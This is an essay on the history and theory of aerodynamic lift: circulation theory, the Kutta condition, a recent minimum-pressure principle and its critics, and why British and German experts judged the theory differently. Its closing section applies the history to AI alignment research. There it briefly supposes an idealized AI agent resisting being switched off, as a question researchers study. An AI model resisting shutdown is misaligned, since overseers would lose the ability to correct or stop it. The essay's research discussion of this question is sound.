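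At the Reynolds numbers of flight, much of the boundary layer is turbulent, with eddies too small and numerous to compute individually in an ordinary calculation. Engineers therefore solve equations for the average flow, as Osborne Reynolds suggested in 1895. Suppose that the forward speed at some point alternates between 1 metre per second above and 1 metre per second below its average, and that the upward speed is 1 metre per second below its average whenever the forward speed is above, and vice versa. Each fluctuation averages to zero, but their product averages to −1, so the eddies carry momentum across the flow. The averaged equations contain products of this kind but do not determine them. Engineers estimate them with a turbulence model, often by treating the effect of the eddies as an extra viscosity, and adjust the model's constants to fit measured flows.

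Calculations of this kind became practical for complete wings in the 1980s and 1990s, and designers now routinely use them to predict lift and drag in cruising flight. They are least reliable near the stall, which British critics had particularly wanted to understand. Researchers don't need a turbulence model if they calculate every eddy. A group in Stockholm did this in 2016 for a wing section at a 5-degree angle of attack and a Reynolds number of 400,000, using about 3.2 billion grid points, but they triggered the turbulence artificially instead of letting it develop naturally.

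Bairstow had hoped to do without experiments, but viscous calculations still depend on them through their turbulence models. Engineers also waited sixty or seventy years for calculations they could use on a real wing. By 1990 designers had been using the circulation theory for about seventy years. However, viscous calculations now cover thick wings, blunt edges and partly separated flows that the circulation theory leaves out, so Bairstow was right that the equations contained much more than a formula for lift.

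Mathematicians also came close to deriving the Kutta condition from the viscous equations. Around 1970 Susan Brown and Keith Stewartson analysed the flow near the sharp trailing edge of a flat plate at a very small angle of attack, for a laminar boundary layer at high Reynolds number R. They obtained Kutta's circulation with a small correction that decreases as R^(−3/8), which is about 0.006 at R = 1 million. Their analysis comes closest to the calculation of Γ that Southwell and Bairstow had found missing from the theory. It does not cover turbulent boundary layers or rounded edges.

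### A minimum principle for the circulation

The Kutta condition requires a sharp trailing edge. In 2022 Gonzalez and Taha proposed a more general rule, based on a principle of mechanics that Carl Friedrich Gauss stated in 1829. Gauss considered objects whose motion is restricted, such as a pendulum bob on a rod. Without the rod, the bob would fall with an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared. The rod allows it to accelerate only along a circular arc. According to Gauss, the bob's actual acceleration is the one closest to free fall that the rod allows. For a bob released from rest at 30 degrees to the vertical, this is 4.9 metres per second squared along the arc, which matches Newton's laws. Any other acceleration along the arc would require a larger force to keep the bob on it.

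In a perfect fluid of constant density, the pressure plays the part of the rod. Without it, each particle would continue in a straight line, and particles would crowd together or run into the wing. The pressure prevents this, and at each moment the fluid accelerates in the way that needs the least pressure force overall, measured by adding up its square. Gonzalez and Taha applied the idea to steady flow. The acceleration of a particle is then **v**·∇**v**, and they proposed that the real circulation is the one that minimises

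S(Γ) = ½ρ ∫ |**v**·∇**v**|² dA

over the whole area around the aerofoil. Since the velocity is the flow without circulation plus Γ times a fixed flow, S is a polynomial of the fourth degree in Γ. According to Taha, its slope is zero at only one real value for the sections they studied.

For every circulation except Kutta's, the speed at a small distance r from the sharp trailing edge of a Joukowski aerofoil grows as 1/√r and the acceleration as 1/r², which makes S infinite. The two rules therefore agree when the edge is sharp, but they differ when it is round. In the simulated case that Taha cites, the section loses about 30 per cent of its lift at 2 degrees, leaving roughly the lift of the sharp-edged section at 1.4 degrees. For a section whose trailing edge has a radius of 0.1 per cent of the chord, or 1.6 millimetres on the monoplane's wing, the minimum principle came closer than Kutta's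 rule to the simulated circulation at each angle. The simulations solved the averaged equations with a turbulence model, so this compares the two theories with another calculation, not with a measurement.

Taha and a colleague also applied the idea to Thom's unsolved case, the rotating cylinder. They found that the ratio of the circulation to its value for a cylinder turning in still air was √(1 − 6/κ²), where κ is the speed of the cylinder's surface divided by the speed of the stream. In 1957 M. B. Glauert, Hermann Glauert's son, had used the boundary-layer equations to calculate the same ratio as 1 − 3/κ² − 3.24/κ⁴. At κ = 5 the two formulas give 0.872 and 0.875, and at κ = 3 they give 0.58 and 0.63. They agree closely at high speeds of rotation, but Taha and his colleague had changed the quantity to be minimised to allow for the rotation, and the correct answer was already available.

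### The objections of Peters and Ormiston

David Peters, of Washington University in St. Louis, and Robert Ormiston, a retired US Army scientist, published their criticism in the *AIAA Journal* in November 2024. A notice from the university calls the paper they were answering "mathematically dubious". But in passages that Taha quotes, Peters and Ormiston describe its predictions for ordinary aerofoils as "entirely reasonable" and see the attraction of a rule that works without a sharp edge.

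Peters and Ormiston's main objection concerns the pressure. Gauss's principle separates forces that merely enforce a restriction, like the pull of the rod, from forces that act independently of it, like gravity. They wrote the pressure around a thin aerofoil as a sum of patterns. The requirement that air cannot pass through the surface fixes the strength of every pattern except the one that belongs to the circulation, Γ. The restrictions hold whatever the strength of this pattern, so they argued that it cannot be a force of restriction and counted it with the independent forces. When they put it into Gauss's formula, Γ cancelled out, so the principle did not determine its value.

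Taha accepts the algebra but not the classification. He replies that the strength of one pressure pattern is undetermined only because the circulation is. Choosing Γ fixes the velocity, which fixes the pressure completely, as a pendulum's motion fixes the pull of its rod. He compares an independent force to a magnet at the pendulum's hinge, which would keep pulling the bob even if the rod broke. None of the pressure would remain if the fluid did not have to keep its volume and flow around the wing. This convincingly answers the claim about the pressure, but it does not show that the steady flow must minimise S.

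The flat plate is a harder case for the minimum principle, which gives no circulation, and therefore no lift, at any angle for a body whose front and rear halves are mirror images. In WashU's *Just keep flying*, Peters objects that a sheet of plywood tied to the roof of a car with a bungee cord will fly off. Taha replies that every steady potential flow is reversible, so a theory that uses only such flows cannot give a symmetrical body any lift without contradicting itself. He adds that Kutta was really concerned with plates whose front edge is slightly rounded, for which the minimum principle also gives Kutta's lift.

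His argument applies to any rule based only on the body's shape and the air's speed. But an engineer who uses Kutta's rule also uses the direction of the stream to decide which edge is the trailing one, and this breaks the symmetry. Rounding the front edge does not resolve the case of a plywood sheet whose front and rear edges are alike, which produces lift even though the minimum principle implies that it should not.

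Aerofoils placed backwards in the stream raise a similar problem. Because potential flow is reversible, the principle predicts lift in the same direction as before, whereas the real force roughly reverses. Taha treats these cases as outside the scope of both theories. Peters and Ormiston also argued that the predicted lift would jump suddenly as an aerofoil became infinitely thin. Taha points out that they sketched their expected results instead of calculating them. His own calculation at 2 degrees gives a smooth curve that almost coincides with the classical one.

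The critics' appeal to an experiment is weaker. In a Hele-Shaw cell, a thin layer of liquid creeps between two glass plates past a small obstacle, and its streamlines look like those of a perfect fluid. An aerofoil in such a cell has no lift, which Peters and Ormiston took as evidence against the minimum principle. Taha answers that friction dominates this flow, which makes it the opposite extreme from a perfect fluid. The average velocity in the cell is also proportional to the pressure gradient. Since the pressure returns to the same value after a complete loop, the circulation is always zero, and the experiment could not have shown lift under either theory.

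### A rule without a proof

*Gauss Principle in Incompressible Flow* (2025) names both sides among the researchers who have recently revived Gauss's principle in fluid mechanics after more than a century of little use. Taha replied to Peters and Ormiston in January 2026, and a month later he set out how much of his theory lacks a proof. In *On the Mathematical Analysis and Physical Implications of the Principle of Minimum Pressure Gradient*, Taha (2026) proves that a smooth flow obeys the Navier–Stokes equations if and only if its acceleration at each instant needs the least pressure force. The theorem fixes the present velocity and varies only its rate of change, whereas the rule for lift compares different velocities that all satisfy the steady equations of a perfect fluid. Taha states that the rule does not follow from the theorem.

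He also gives a simple example in which the same inference fails. A point with coordinates x and y moves so as to minimise, at every instant, the quantity

(ẋ + x³)² + (ẏ + yx²)² + (y − 3)²

where the dots mean rates of change. The last term does not depend on these rates, so it has no effect on the motion, and the point moves with ẋ = −x³ and ẏ = −yx². It can rest anywhere on the line x = 0, just as a perfect fluid can flow steadily with any circulation. From any starting position off that line, it approaches the place where x and y are both zero. But for a point at rest, the quantity is smallest at x = 0, y = 3. A system can thus minimise something at every moment and still settle where that thing is not at its minimum. Taha notes that the example does not come from mechanics, so it does not refute his rule for lift. He also proves that the inference is valid if the pressure force never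 increases as the flow settles down, but nobody has shown that this is true of the flow around a wing.

The minimum principle therefore has much the same standing as the Kutta condition had in 1910. It is an additional rule that agrees with some calculations and covers some new cases, but it does not come from the equations of a viscous fluid. To change this, Taha proposes a "conjecture draft" for mathematicians to make precise. If the steady flow outside the boundary layer of a smooth body approaches some potential flow as the viscosity falls towards zero, that potential flow should have a circulation that minimises S. In 1912, Kármán and Rubach had called the same limit the fundamental point of the resistance problem. Peters told WashU that he still wants to derive the Kutta condition from first principles.

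## Why Cambridge and Göttingen judged the theory differently

Nobody in 1910 could derive the value of the circulation from the equations of viscous flow, and experts in both Britain and Germany knew it. The Göttingen experts regarded this as a tolerable gap in a useful theory, while most of the British experts saw it as a reason to look for a different one. In *The Enigma of the Aerofoil*, David Bloor attributes the difference to the two groups' education and the institutions they worked for. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's summary of his project, mathematical physicists from Cambridge dominated British aerodynamics, while the German experts were mathematically sophisticated engineers from the technical universities (*Technische Hochschulen*).

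The British knew of the German work, and Rayleigh had already connected circulation with a sideways force in his paper on tennis balls. Bloor therefore rejected the explanation that the Germans were lucky enough to think of circulation and the British were not. He also recognised that attributing the disagreement to "different cultures" is close to a truism, because it only renames the disagreement. He had to show what each group had learned, what kind of work its institutions rewarded, and how these things affected its judgement of the theory.

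### The Mathematical Tripos

Until 1909 Cambridge ranked the successful candidates in the Mathematical Tripos, its honours examination in mathematics. Those in the top class were called wranglers, and the highest ranked was the Senior Wrangler. The 1854 examination, which the physicist James Clerk Maxwell took, had 211 questions in 16 papers over eight days. Ambitious students paid private coaches, who trained them to solve difficult problems quickly.

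George Stokes went through this system before he derived the equations of viscous flow. According to *Stokes's Fundamental Contributions*, he arrived in Cambridge in 1837 and studied with William Hopkins, a coach known as the "Senior Wrangler-maker". In 1841 Stokes came first in the Tripos and won the first Smith's Prize, awarded in a further competition for the best mathematicians. He took up hydrodynamics, then neglected in Cambridge, at Hopkins's suggestion. Rayleigh came first in the Tripos in 1865, and Lamb came second in 1872.

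Examiners sometimes set recent research as a question. In the Smith's Prize examination of 1854, as Galileo Unbound's *Maxwellian Steampunk and the Origins of Maxwell's Equations* relates, they asked for a proof of what mathematicians now call Stokes's theorem. Maxwell could not prove it but won the prize anyway. For a fluid, the theorem says that the circulation around a loop equals the total vorticity, or spin, passing through any surface that the loop bounds:

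Γ = ∫ ω dA

where ω is the part of the vorticity at right angles to the surface and dA is a small piece of its area. Cambridge was thus examining students on the mathematics of circulation half a century before Kutta applied it to a wing, so unfamiliar mathematics cannot have been the obstacle.

*Fluids Fluorescence and a Hat Full of Beetles* (Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, 2019) explains that Cambridge men such as Stokes practised natural philosophy. They did experiments as well as theory, and they developed mathematics because physical problems required it. Stokes studied fluorescence at home with infusions of horse-chestnut bark, and Rayleigh won a Nobel Prize for weighing gases and discovering argon. *Flying*'s description of the British experts as "pure mathematicians in the last degree" is therefore misleading. A pure mathematician could have accepted the circulation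 theory as correct reasoning about an imaginary fluid, but a physicist who wanted to know why air holds up a wing had more reason to object.

In the preface to his *Aerodynamics*, Lanchester explained why he had avoided the usual style of mathematical physics. He wrote that a modern treatise begins with the most general form of the equations and derives the simple cases later, so readers with only moderate mathematics often get lost at the start. The circulation theory reversed this order by beginning with a simple case and adding a special rule for the trailing edge.

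### Technical mechanics and Klein's institutes

German science was also divided between theory and practice. According to Eckert, university physicists studied hydrodynamics, which could solve few practical problems, while engineers at the technical universities used a separate subject called hydraulics. Germany's encyclopaedia of mathematics assigned the two subjects to different authors. A German hydrodynamics textbook from 1900 showed the same disdain for engineers' methods as Cambridge, dismissing most results of hydraulics as empirical formulas with a very narrow range.

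Hydraulics belonged to technical mechanics, the mathematical mechanics that engineers learned. August Föppl, who taught Prandtl in Munich, wrote the field's best-known textbook, six volumes of lectures published between 1898 and 1910. The lectures covered graphical methods and the strength of materials as well as more advanced theory. Hiersemann's *Der Leipziger Gewerbeschullehrer August Föppl und die Theoretisierung der Technik* traces Föppl's scientific approach to his earlier years teaching at a trade school in Leipzig.

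A standard problem from this field asks how far a beam sags when it rests on supports at both ends and carries a load P in the middle. The usual answer is

δ = PL³/(48EI)

where L is the length between the supports, E is the stiffness of the material and I depends on the size and shape of the cross-section. The derivation assumes that the beam only bends. In fact neighbouring slices of it also slide slightly past each other, and this adds to the sag. For a steel beam with a rectangular section of depth h, the extra sag is a fraction of about 3.1(h/L)² of the calculated one. That is less than 1 per cent if the beam is twenty times as long as it is deep, and about 12 per cent if it is only five times as long. An engineer who knows these figures can safely use a formula whose assumptions are false.

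Prandtl wrote his doctoral thesis on the buckling of beams. Like beam theory, his lifting-line theory rests on a false assumption that causes little error within known limits.

He also came to the boundary layer through an engineering job. Eckert relates that in 1901 Prandtl was working in a machine factory whose system for sucking up shavings and dust used too much power, because the air separated from the walls where the pipes widened. Prandtl redesigned the joints, and the firm patented the design and paid him a share of the profit for many years. He kept wondering why a flow leaves a wall, and three years later he answered the question with his boundary-layer theory.

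By then Felix Klein wanted to bring this kind of work into a traditional university. In *From "Mixed" to "Applied" Mathematics*, a report on a historical workshop, Epple, Kjeldsen and Siegmund-Schultze (2013) warn that "applied mathematics" has never had a fixed meaning. They associate Klein with its establishment around 1900 as a separate field with its own institutes and journals. In 1904 Klein brought Prandtl to Göttingen as professor of technical physics and made him joint director, with the mathematician Carl Runge, of a new institute for applied mathematics and mechanics. Prandtl was soon helping to run Klein's seminars on elasticity and electrical technology.

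Klein opened the 1907–08 seminar on hydrodynamics by saying that he wanted to connect theory with "observation, experiment, construction". Three talks dealt with the waves, propellers and resistance of ships, when Germany was rapidly enlarging its navy. Theodore von Kármán spoke on discontinuous flow, including the force on an inclined plate. He showed that the old theory of impacts was wrong, but he raised no doubts about the solution with surfaces of discontinuity. Göttingen had thus not yet rejected the theory that British experts favoured. Kármán and Rubach rejected it about four years later, in January 1912.

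Klein also looked for outside money. In December 1906 he proposed a testing station for model airships to a group of industrialists, politicians and officers. It opened in 1908 in a small hut on the edge of town and was supposed to last three years. The station had to produce results that airship builders could use, and during the war the army became its main customer. A Cambridge mathematician who wrote papers on discontinuous flow faced no comparable pressure, although the National Physical Laboratory, where Bairstow worked, also tested models for builders.

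### What each group meant by rigour

Bairstow stated the British demand most fully in 1923, when he proposed to deduce lift, drag and the stall from the equations of viscous flow. By this standard, good predictions could not justify the circulation theory, because false assumptions can lead to a true result. A critic could add that nobody can tell when such a theory will fail without knowing why it works.

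This demand cannot explain why British researchers preferred Rayleigh's flow before about 1915, because Rayleigh's flow also assumes a perfect fluid. A clearer difference between the two theories is that Rayleigh's gave a single force for each angle, while the circulation theory needed the Kutta condition to select one. To someone trained on examination problems, a theory that needed such a rule would look like a question with information missing.

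British researchers wanted a theory of the wing that also covered the stall. Rayleigh's formula, which came from the theory of discontinuous flow, applied at every angle of attack, whereas Kutta's was useful only at small angles. The theory of discontinuous flow was therefore more general, and it left the theorist fewer choices to make, although it predicted far too little lift.

The Germans had strict standards of their own, mostly about the size and cause of errors. Georg Fuhrmann, for example, tested airship models at Göttingen whose shapes he had designed mathematically. He placed imaginary sources and sinks, points where fluid appears and disappears, along a line in a uniform stream. A source that releases 0.2 cubic metres of fluid per second into a stream of 10 metres per second pushes the stream apart until the released fluid fills a circle about 16 centimetres across. Sinks further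 back close the shape again. Fuhrmann built models with these outlines so that he could compare the pressures measured in the wind tunnel with the exact pressures calculated for a frictionless fluid.

Fuhrmann compared the calculated and measured pressures on six models of equal diameter and volume. They agreed closely around the front, but at the stern they differed by amounts that depended on the shape. He explained this by Prandtl's boundary layer, which separates where the pressure rises. Such a body has no drag in a perfect fluid, so he could trace the drag to its source from the difference between theory and measurement. He could then use the limits of the calculation, and the physical reason for them, to choose a better airship.

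Göttingen's researchers could also mistake a real effect for an error. In 1912 their figure for the drag of a sphere disagreed so badly with Gustave Eiffel's that they suspected him of leaving out a factor of 2. Eiffel repeated his tests and found that the drag coefficient drops suddenly above a certain speed, which the Göttingen tunnel could not reach. Prandtl's group fitted a nozzle to get faster air and confirmed the result. They attributed the drop to the boundary layer becoming turbulent, which makes it follow the sphere further round and leave a narrower wake. In 1914 Prandtl tested this by fixing a thin wire around a sphere to make the layer turbulent, and smoke showed that the wake shrank.

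In his postwar report for American engineers, Prandtl first acknowledged that all real fluids have friction. He then proposed to treat air as frictionless in general, with exceptions for the layers in contact with a solid, chosen to agree with experiment as far as possible. A Cambridge physicist might well ask what kind of law permits exceptions, and one of Bloor's chapters is titled "The Laws of Prandtl and the Laws of Nature".

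Prandtl had an argument for his exceptions. In 1904 he had obtained the boundary-layer equations by dropping small terms from the Navier–Stokes equations, but he stated the resulting flow along a plate without proof and left his student Heinrich Blasius to work out the details. A century later, *Boundary layers and the vanishing viscosity limit for incompressible 2D flow* (2007) called boundary-layer theory a cornerstone of fluid mechanics that still "lacks a rational framework". British critics were therefore asking a serious mathematical question, but engineers could not wait for the answer before designing wings.

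Disagreements of this kind continued after the dispute over lift. Around 1950, mathematicians and engineers who specialized in flight near the speed of sound still preferred sharply different procedures. By then Kármán was a leading spokesman for aerodynamics in disputes with mathematicians, and the American mathematician Garrett Birkhoff spoke for the mathematicians.

### Explaining success and failure alike

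Bloor's history follows a rule from the "strong programme", an approach to the sociology of science that he, Barry Barnes and others developed at Edinburgh in the 1970s. Earlier sociologists had mostly described scientific institutions and activities, but the Edinburgh group, as Physics World explains, wanted to find what causes scientific theories to have the content they do. Bloor told Briatte (2007) that the group's founder, David Edge, had trained as a radio astronomer and probably chose colleagues who shared his interest in causal explanation.

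The rule, called symmetry, requires a historian to explain successful and unsuccessful beliefs by the same kinds of cause. A historian who follows it cannot say that the Germans accepted circulation because it was true and the British rejected it because of their schooling. If the Tripos helps to explain British resistance, technical mechanics must help to explain German acceptance. In *Why airplanes fly* (2013), a review for *Metascience*, Eric Schatzberg singles out this refusal to use social causes for the British failure alone and credits it with "penetrating insights" into how engineers and physicists reason with mathematics.

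Harry Collins (2015), in *Symmetry, Forced Asymmetry, Direct Apprehension and Elective Modernism*, illustrates the rule with the Christian mass. Many people in Northern Ireland believe that the bread and wine represent the body and blood of Christ, while many in the south of the island believe that they become his body and blood. A sociologist explains both beliefs by upbringing, which leaves open who is right. To explain one belief by upbringing and the other by its truth, the sociologist would have to show that believers could perceive that truth directly, without interpretation.

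In *What Strong Sociologists can Learn from Critical Realism*, the philosopher Christopher Norris (2014) used Bloor's book to test the whole strong programme. Critical realists hold that the world works independently of what anyone believes, and that science can discover how. Norris admired the book's extensive historical evidence and called it the crowning statement of four decades of work, but he opposed its philosophy. According to Collins, Norris repeated the biologist Richard Dawkins's argument that nobody is a relativist at 30,000 feet, since passengers would rather sit in a Boeing than an imitation aeroplane.

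Collins replies that passengers can tell which aeroplane is safer but know the theory behind it only from others. The early history of flight supports him, because designers built working aeroplanes while experts still disagreed about lift. His answer is weaker for people who tested the theory themselves. Bryant and Williams measured the circulation around an aerofoil and its lift separately, and the two results could have been inconsistent. Collins would point out that such tests rely on instruments and earlier results that the experimenters take on trust. They do, but the outcome may still have contributed to the change of opinion in Britain.

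Bloor (2014), in *Reply to Christopher Norris*, objects that Norris mistook symmetry for "parity of esteem", or treating both theories as equally good. He also maintains that sociology of this kind can be realist. Collins goes further than this defence requires, advising sociologists to proceed as though nature had no influence on what people come to believe about it. Bloor's main argument depends only on the claim that the two groups were studying the same air, knew much the same equations and still reached different conclusions.

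Collins accepts that once scientists almost completely agree, a historian could explain the winning belief by its truth, though he doubts that anyone would learn much from this. Scientists have probably now reached that level of agreement about lift at small angles. But Lamb and Prandtl had no such agreement to guide them in 1910, so the later agreement cannot explain why they chose differently.

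### War, prejudice and other explanations

Flying suggests a less philosophical reason for the delay, that the British could not get German work during the war. This explains the delay for Prandtl's lifting-line theory, which he had not published even in Germany when the war began. But the two-dimensional theory was in print by 1911, and British mathematicians spent the three years before the war on discontinuous flow. Nor does the war explain why Southwell still objected in 1930, nine years after Glauert's first report. Mainly, the war kept the British from seeing the formulas for induced drag and the tests that best supported the theory for five or six years.

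Hostility to Germany may also have played a part. Bloor titled one of his chapters "We Have Nothing to Learn from the Hun", in quotation marks. But hostility cannot explain why the British doubted the theory before the war, when Lanchester, an Englishman, proposed it. Soon after the war, British laboratories studied German measurements, and even Bairstow, the theory's most ambitious opponent, used Prandtl's boundary-layer equations.

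Some writers blame the neglect of Lanchester on snobbery, but there is evidence that counts against this. Flying says that the "tripos set" looked down on him because he had gone to a technical school. Cummings lists Lanchester's education as two years at the Hartley Institution in Southampton and three at the Normal School of Science in Kensington, followed by jobs as a draughtsman at the Patent Office and works manager of a gas-engine company. His path was certainly different from Rayleigh's, but Bairstow had studied at the same college in Kensington, by then renamed the Royal College of Science, and became one of the most influential figures in British aerodynamics. Lanchester also had a seat on the Advisory Committee from the start.

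Lanchester's obscure writing is a better explanation, at least for the reception of his book. It does not apply to Kutta, who used conformal maps that any good wrangler could follow. Rayleigh could have developed the theory from his own work on tennis balls without reading either man. Why he did not is a puzzle that the historian Jed Buchwald stresses in his comment on *The Enigma of the Aerofoil*.

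British researchers also gave priority to stability. George Hartley Bryan worked out a theory that treats the aeroplane as a rigid body and determines whether a small disturbance dies away or grows. The air forces enter his equations as constants, which the National Physical Laboratory could measure on models, so this work did not require a theory of lift. Success with stability probably made a theory of lift seem less urgent in Britain, but it does not explain why those who did consider the circulation theory judged it so harshly.

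Finally, the British may have had a sound argument. Starr thinks that the Advisory Committee had "good reason" to reject circulation. The early evidence was also modest, as Kutta could offer only a rough agreement with old whirling-arm measurements. But the German experts knew Kelvin's theorem too, and they concluded that friction must start the circulation, not that the theory was wrong. The British also applied the argument unevenly, since they kept publishing work on Rayleigh's flow, which was open to a similar objection.

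The strength of the objection therefore explains why a reasonable person could reject the theory in 1910, but not why the rejections came mostly from one side. Bloor's explanation accounts for that imbalance better than its rivals do, but it explains less well why opinion changed. Lamb and Taylor had the same education in 1925 as in 1910, but by then the evidence had changed and included a direct measurement of circulation.

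### Exceptions to the pattern

Glauert is the most important exception, since he had done as well at Cambridge as most of the theory's critics and became its chief advocate in Britain. He may have differed from them because he took the final part of the Tripos after the university had abolished the order of merit, and because he worked at Farnborough, where engineers needed answers about real aeroplanes. His German family background and his visit to Prandtl may also have influenced him. If his workplace mattered more than his degree, his case still fits Bloor's emphasis on institutions, but it weakens any claim that the Tripos alone determined how people judged the theory.

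Bairstow was also an exception, because he had not trained at Cambridge but demanded a full deduction from the equations of viscous flow more insistently than most Cambridge men. Johnson nevertheless presents him as the representative of Cambridge mathematics.

Mathematicians with no link to Cambridge also studied discontinuous flow. In Padua, Tullio Levi-Civita developed the theory for curved bodies, and Henri Villat extended it in France. Their interest suggests that the theory appealed to mathematicians in general.

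The German side was mixed as well. Kutta had studied mathematics, not engineering, at the universities of Breslau and Munich. The applied mathematician Richard von Mises worked on flight but never gained the reputation in fluid dynamics that he had in mathematics. In *Applied Mathematics versus Fluid Dynamics*, Siegmund-Schultze uses von Mises's career to study both conflict and cooperation between the two disciplines.

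Joukowski and his student Sergei Chaplygin, both university mathematicians in Moscow, adopted circulation without difficulty. *Mikhail Alekseevich Lavrentiev and Fluid Dynamics* (2026) credits Chaplygin's school with new models of the flow over a wing and with extending the range in which they applied. Advanced mathematical training therefore did not by itself prevent acceptance of the theory. But Joukowski also taught at a technical school, so contact with engineers could still explain why some mathematicians accepted the theory and others resisted it.

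### How much depends on one book

For *The Enigma of the Aerofoil*, which came out of a research project funded from 2003 to 2007, Bloor used restricted technical reports, minutes of meetings and private letters, many of them never published before. The accounts in *Flying* and by Starr, Johnson, Schatzberg and Norris all discuss his book, so their agreement about British attitudes is not independent confirmation. The reviews quoted by the publisher are predictably full of praise. In one, Daniela Helbig of the University of Sydney calls the book one of the most convincing demonstrations in decades that knowledge has a social as well as an intellectual side.

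Bloor has since found a similar pattern in wartime research on tired pilots, in which British, German and American groups reached different conclusions that reflected their disciplines. This adds only a little support, because the same historian applied the same approach.

Other historians have covered parts of the subject. Eckert's biography of Prandtl supports Bloor's description of Göttingen. Galison's *Atmospheric Flight in the Twentieth Century* includes an essay by Takehiko Hashimoto on wind tunnels and the beginnings of aeronautical research in Britain. The Royal Society's referee reports record what Lamb, Love and Taylor recommended, but seldom why they preferred one theory of lift to another. Bloor's selection from the British committee's papers remains the main source on its private reasoning.

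## Rigour and usability in judging theories of AI alignment

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems, including ones far more capable than today's, pursue the aims people intend. Researchers use theories of idealized agents to try to prove how a system that chooses its actions well must behave. For example, they ask whether it would resist being switched off or could build a successor with the same aims.

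Supporters and critics of AI alignment theories argue about how exact a theory must be, and how closely it must match real systems, before anyone should rely on it. British and German experts on lift had much the same argument. Several people in the alignment debate have drawn on early aviation, though mostly the story of the Wright brothers.

### The Wright brothers and the rocket to the Moon

The Wrights are a popular example because a mistake could have killed them. Lilienthal had died after losing control of a glider, and the brothers decided that control was the main problem. They worked on gliders for years before they added an engine. Sometimes they flew a glider from the ground like a kite, and when they went up themselves they stayed low over the sand at Kitty Hawk. Samuel Langley put power first and hoped to steer once his machine was in the air, but it crashed into the water.

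Some writers on AI risk describe the Wrights' method as trial and error. Others answer that the brothers had to avoid trial and error with complete aeroplanes. The Wrights had no reliable theory, and they discarded the published tables of air forces and built a wind tunnel to make their own measurements. They learned most of what they needed from kites, gliders, birds and separate tests of parts, at little risk to themselves. On this reading, AI researchers should ask what could serve as their wind tunnel.

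The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that did much of the early work on theories of agents, preferred to compare its work to a flight to the Moon. Its essay *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* distinguishes between getting a rocket safely off the ground, choosing a landing site, and making the rocket arrive there. MIRI compared its research to the last of these.

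A later version of the analogy is a dialogue set in a world whose engineers have rockets but neither calculus nor Newton's laws. The mathematicians there want to start by studying a cannonball that circles the earth for ever. Nobody needs such a cannonball, but people who cannot work out its path have little hope of aiming a rocket at the Moon. The cannonball stands for a system that passes on its aims unchanged to the systems it builds. One critic replied that engineers could launch some rockets, record the Moon's position and the direction of thrust, and fit a curve to the results. A defender of the dialogue doubted that basic research works that way. He added that the analogy was meant only to illustrate how little MIRI thinks anyone understands about alignment, not to prove it.

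MIRI's researchers have also complained that AI used to be a science of the mind and now consists of building enormous networks that nobody understands. A critic compared this to saying that aerodynamics was a science until people started building planes. The reply was that the Wrights understood flight much better than anyone understands a language model. The history of lift supports the critic on one point, because Prandtl's theory of the finite wing and the British measurements of circulation came after people had begun to fly.

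Only *The Kutta Condition of AI*, a short blog post, borrows a term from the circulation theory itself. It argues that companies can use language models responsibly before anyone can explain them, if they monitor the models closely, limit the damage a failure could do, and keep people in charge where mistakes would be most serious. The post uses "Kutta condition" as a label for engineering that runs ahead of theory, but the real Kutta condition was part of a working theory, even though nobody had derived the condition. The post contrasts practical methods with complete theory, and so leaves out the incomplete theory that designers were using by the early 1920s.

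None of these writers mentions the dispute between the British and German experts. That dispute suits questions about theory better than the Wrights' story does, because both sides had theories to compare.

### How exact a theory of agents must be

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018, according to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*. He meant the belief that intelligence is more like momentum than evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in a short equation and prove things about it, but there is no such equation for an organism's fitness, which depends on the whole organism and its surroundings. If intelligence is like fitness, there may be no exact theory of agents to find.

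Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, doubted that MIRI's theories would help even if they existed. The wiki page turns his comments into an argument with three premises:

1. It is very hard to use an imprecise theory to build something two or more levels above it.
2. Advanced AI systems are at least two levels above MIRI's theories. A theory would first have to change how people do machine learning, and machine learning would then have to produce the system.
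3. Mathematical theories of agents that are part of the world they reason about will always be imprecise in this sense.

Abram Demski of MIRI thought that learning to build an agent from first principles would also help researchers predict, at least roughly, systems that others had built differently. The wiki page suggests that he would therefore deny that the theories must stay imprecise, while MIRI's Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky would be more likely to deny that imprecise theories are so hard to build on. Another difficulty for all three, according to the page, is that even an exact theory may be little help with a system that nobody designed according to it.

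Others in the discussion pointed out that people build on imprecise theories all the time. Managers improve companies using theories that are far from exact. Computers keep working when a few transistors fail, because their designers allowed for such failures at the next level up.

Lift is another case of building on an imprecise theory. Prandtl's theory of the finite wing rested on the two-dimensional theory, which gave too much lift, and the corrections for wind-tunnel walls rested on Prandtl's theory. This worked because engineers took measurements between these steps instead of relying on predictions throughout. Suppose the two-dimensional theory overestimates lift by 10 per cent, giving a coefficient of 0.66 instead of 0.60. Induced drag depends on the square of the lift, so for a wing of aspect ratio 6 the calculated drag coefficient is 0.023 instead of 0.019, an error of 21 per cent.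 An engineer who measures the lift and puts 0.60 into the formula removes the error in lift before it becomes a larger error in drag.

Shah's first premise is therefore plausible for a long chain of pure calculation, but much weaker where people can check each level against measurements. Theorists of agents may need such checks more than they need an exact theory.

When *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) defended mathematical research on agents, Ngo commented that his position had changed "dramatically" and was now very close to the view he had once criticised.

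### Tests from the history of lift

A theory can make unreal assumptions and still be useful. Critics often complain that theories of agents describe idealized systems, and Nate Showell, who also commented on Altair's essay, compared the field to string theory, which also cannot be tested by experiment because of its subject matter. But the more useful theory of lift was the more idealized one. Kutta and Prandtl assumed a fluid that does not exist, while Bairstow and Southwell wanted to start from the equations of real air and could not solve them for a wing.

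The way circulation theory earned engineers' trust suggests four questions to ask about other idealized theories:

- **Does it predict something measurable?** Prandtl's conversion formulas did, as the test with seven wings showed.
- **Do its users know where it stops working?** Engineers knew that circulation theory failed at large angles and lifting-line theory on very short wings.
- **Can anyone explain why the omissions matter so little?** Prandtl could, with his boundary layer.
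- **Can people use it while they still disagree about its foundations?** The formulas for converting measurements did not require the Kutta condition.

Altair's research is a useful case because he has described it frankly. He wants to find the right mathematical definition of an agent and then prove theorems about agents, including corrigible agents, which would let people correct them. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* (2025) describes a similar mission for the research group Dovetail, which is to use foundational mathematics to understand "the nature of AI agents". Altair spends his time reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems. He wrote that he had never thought "what I need now is to run an experiment".

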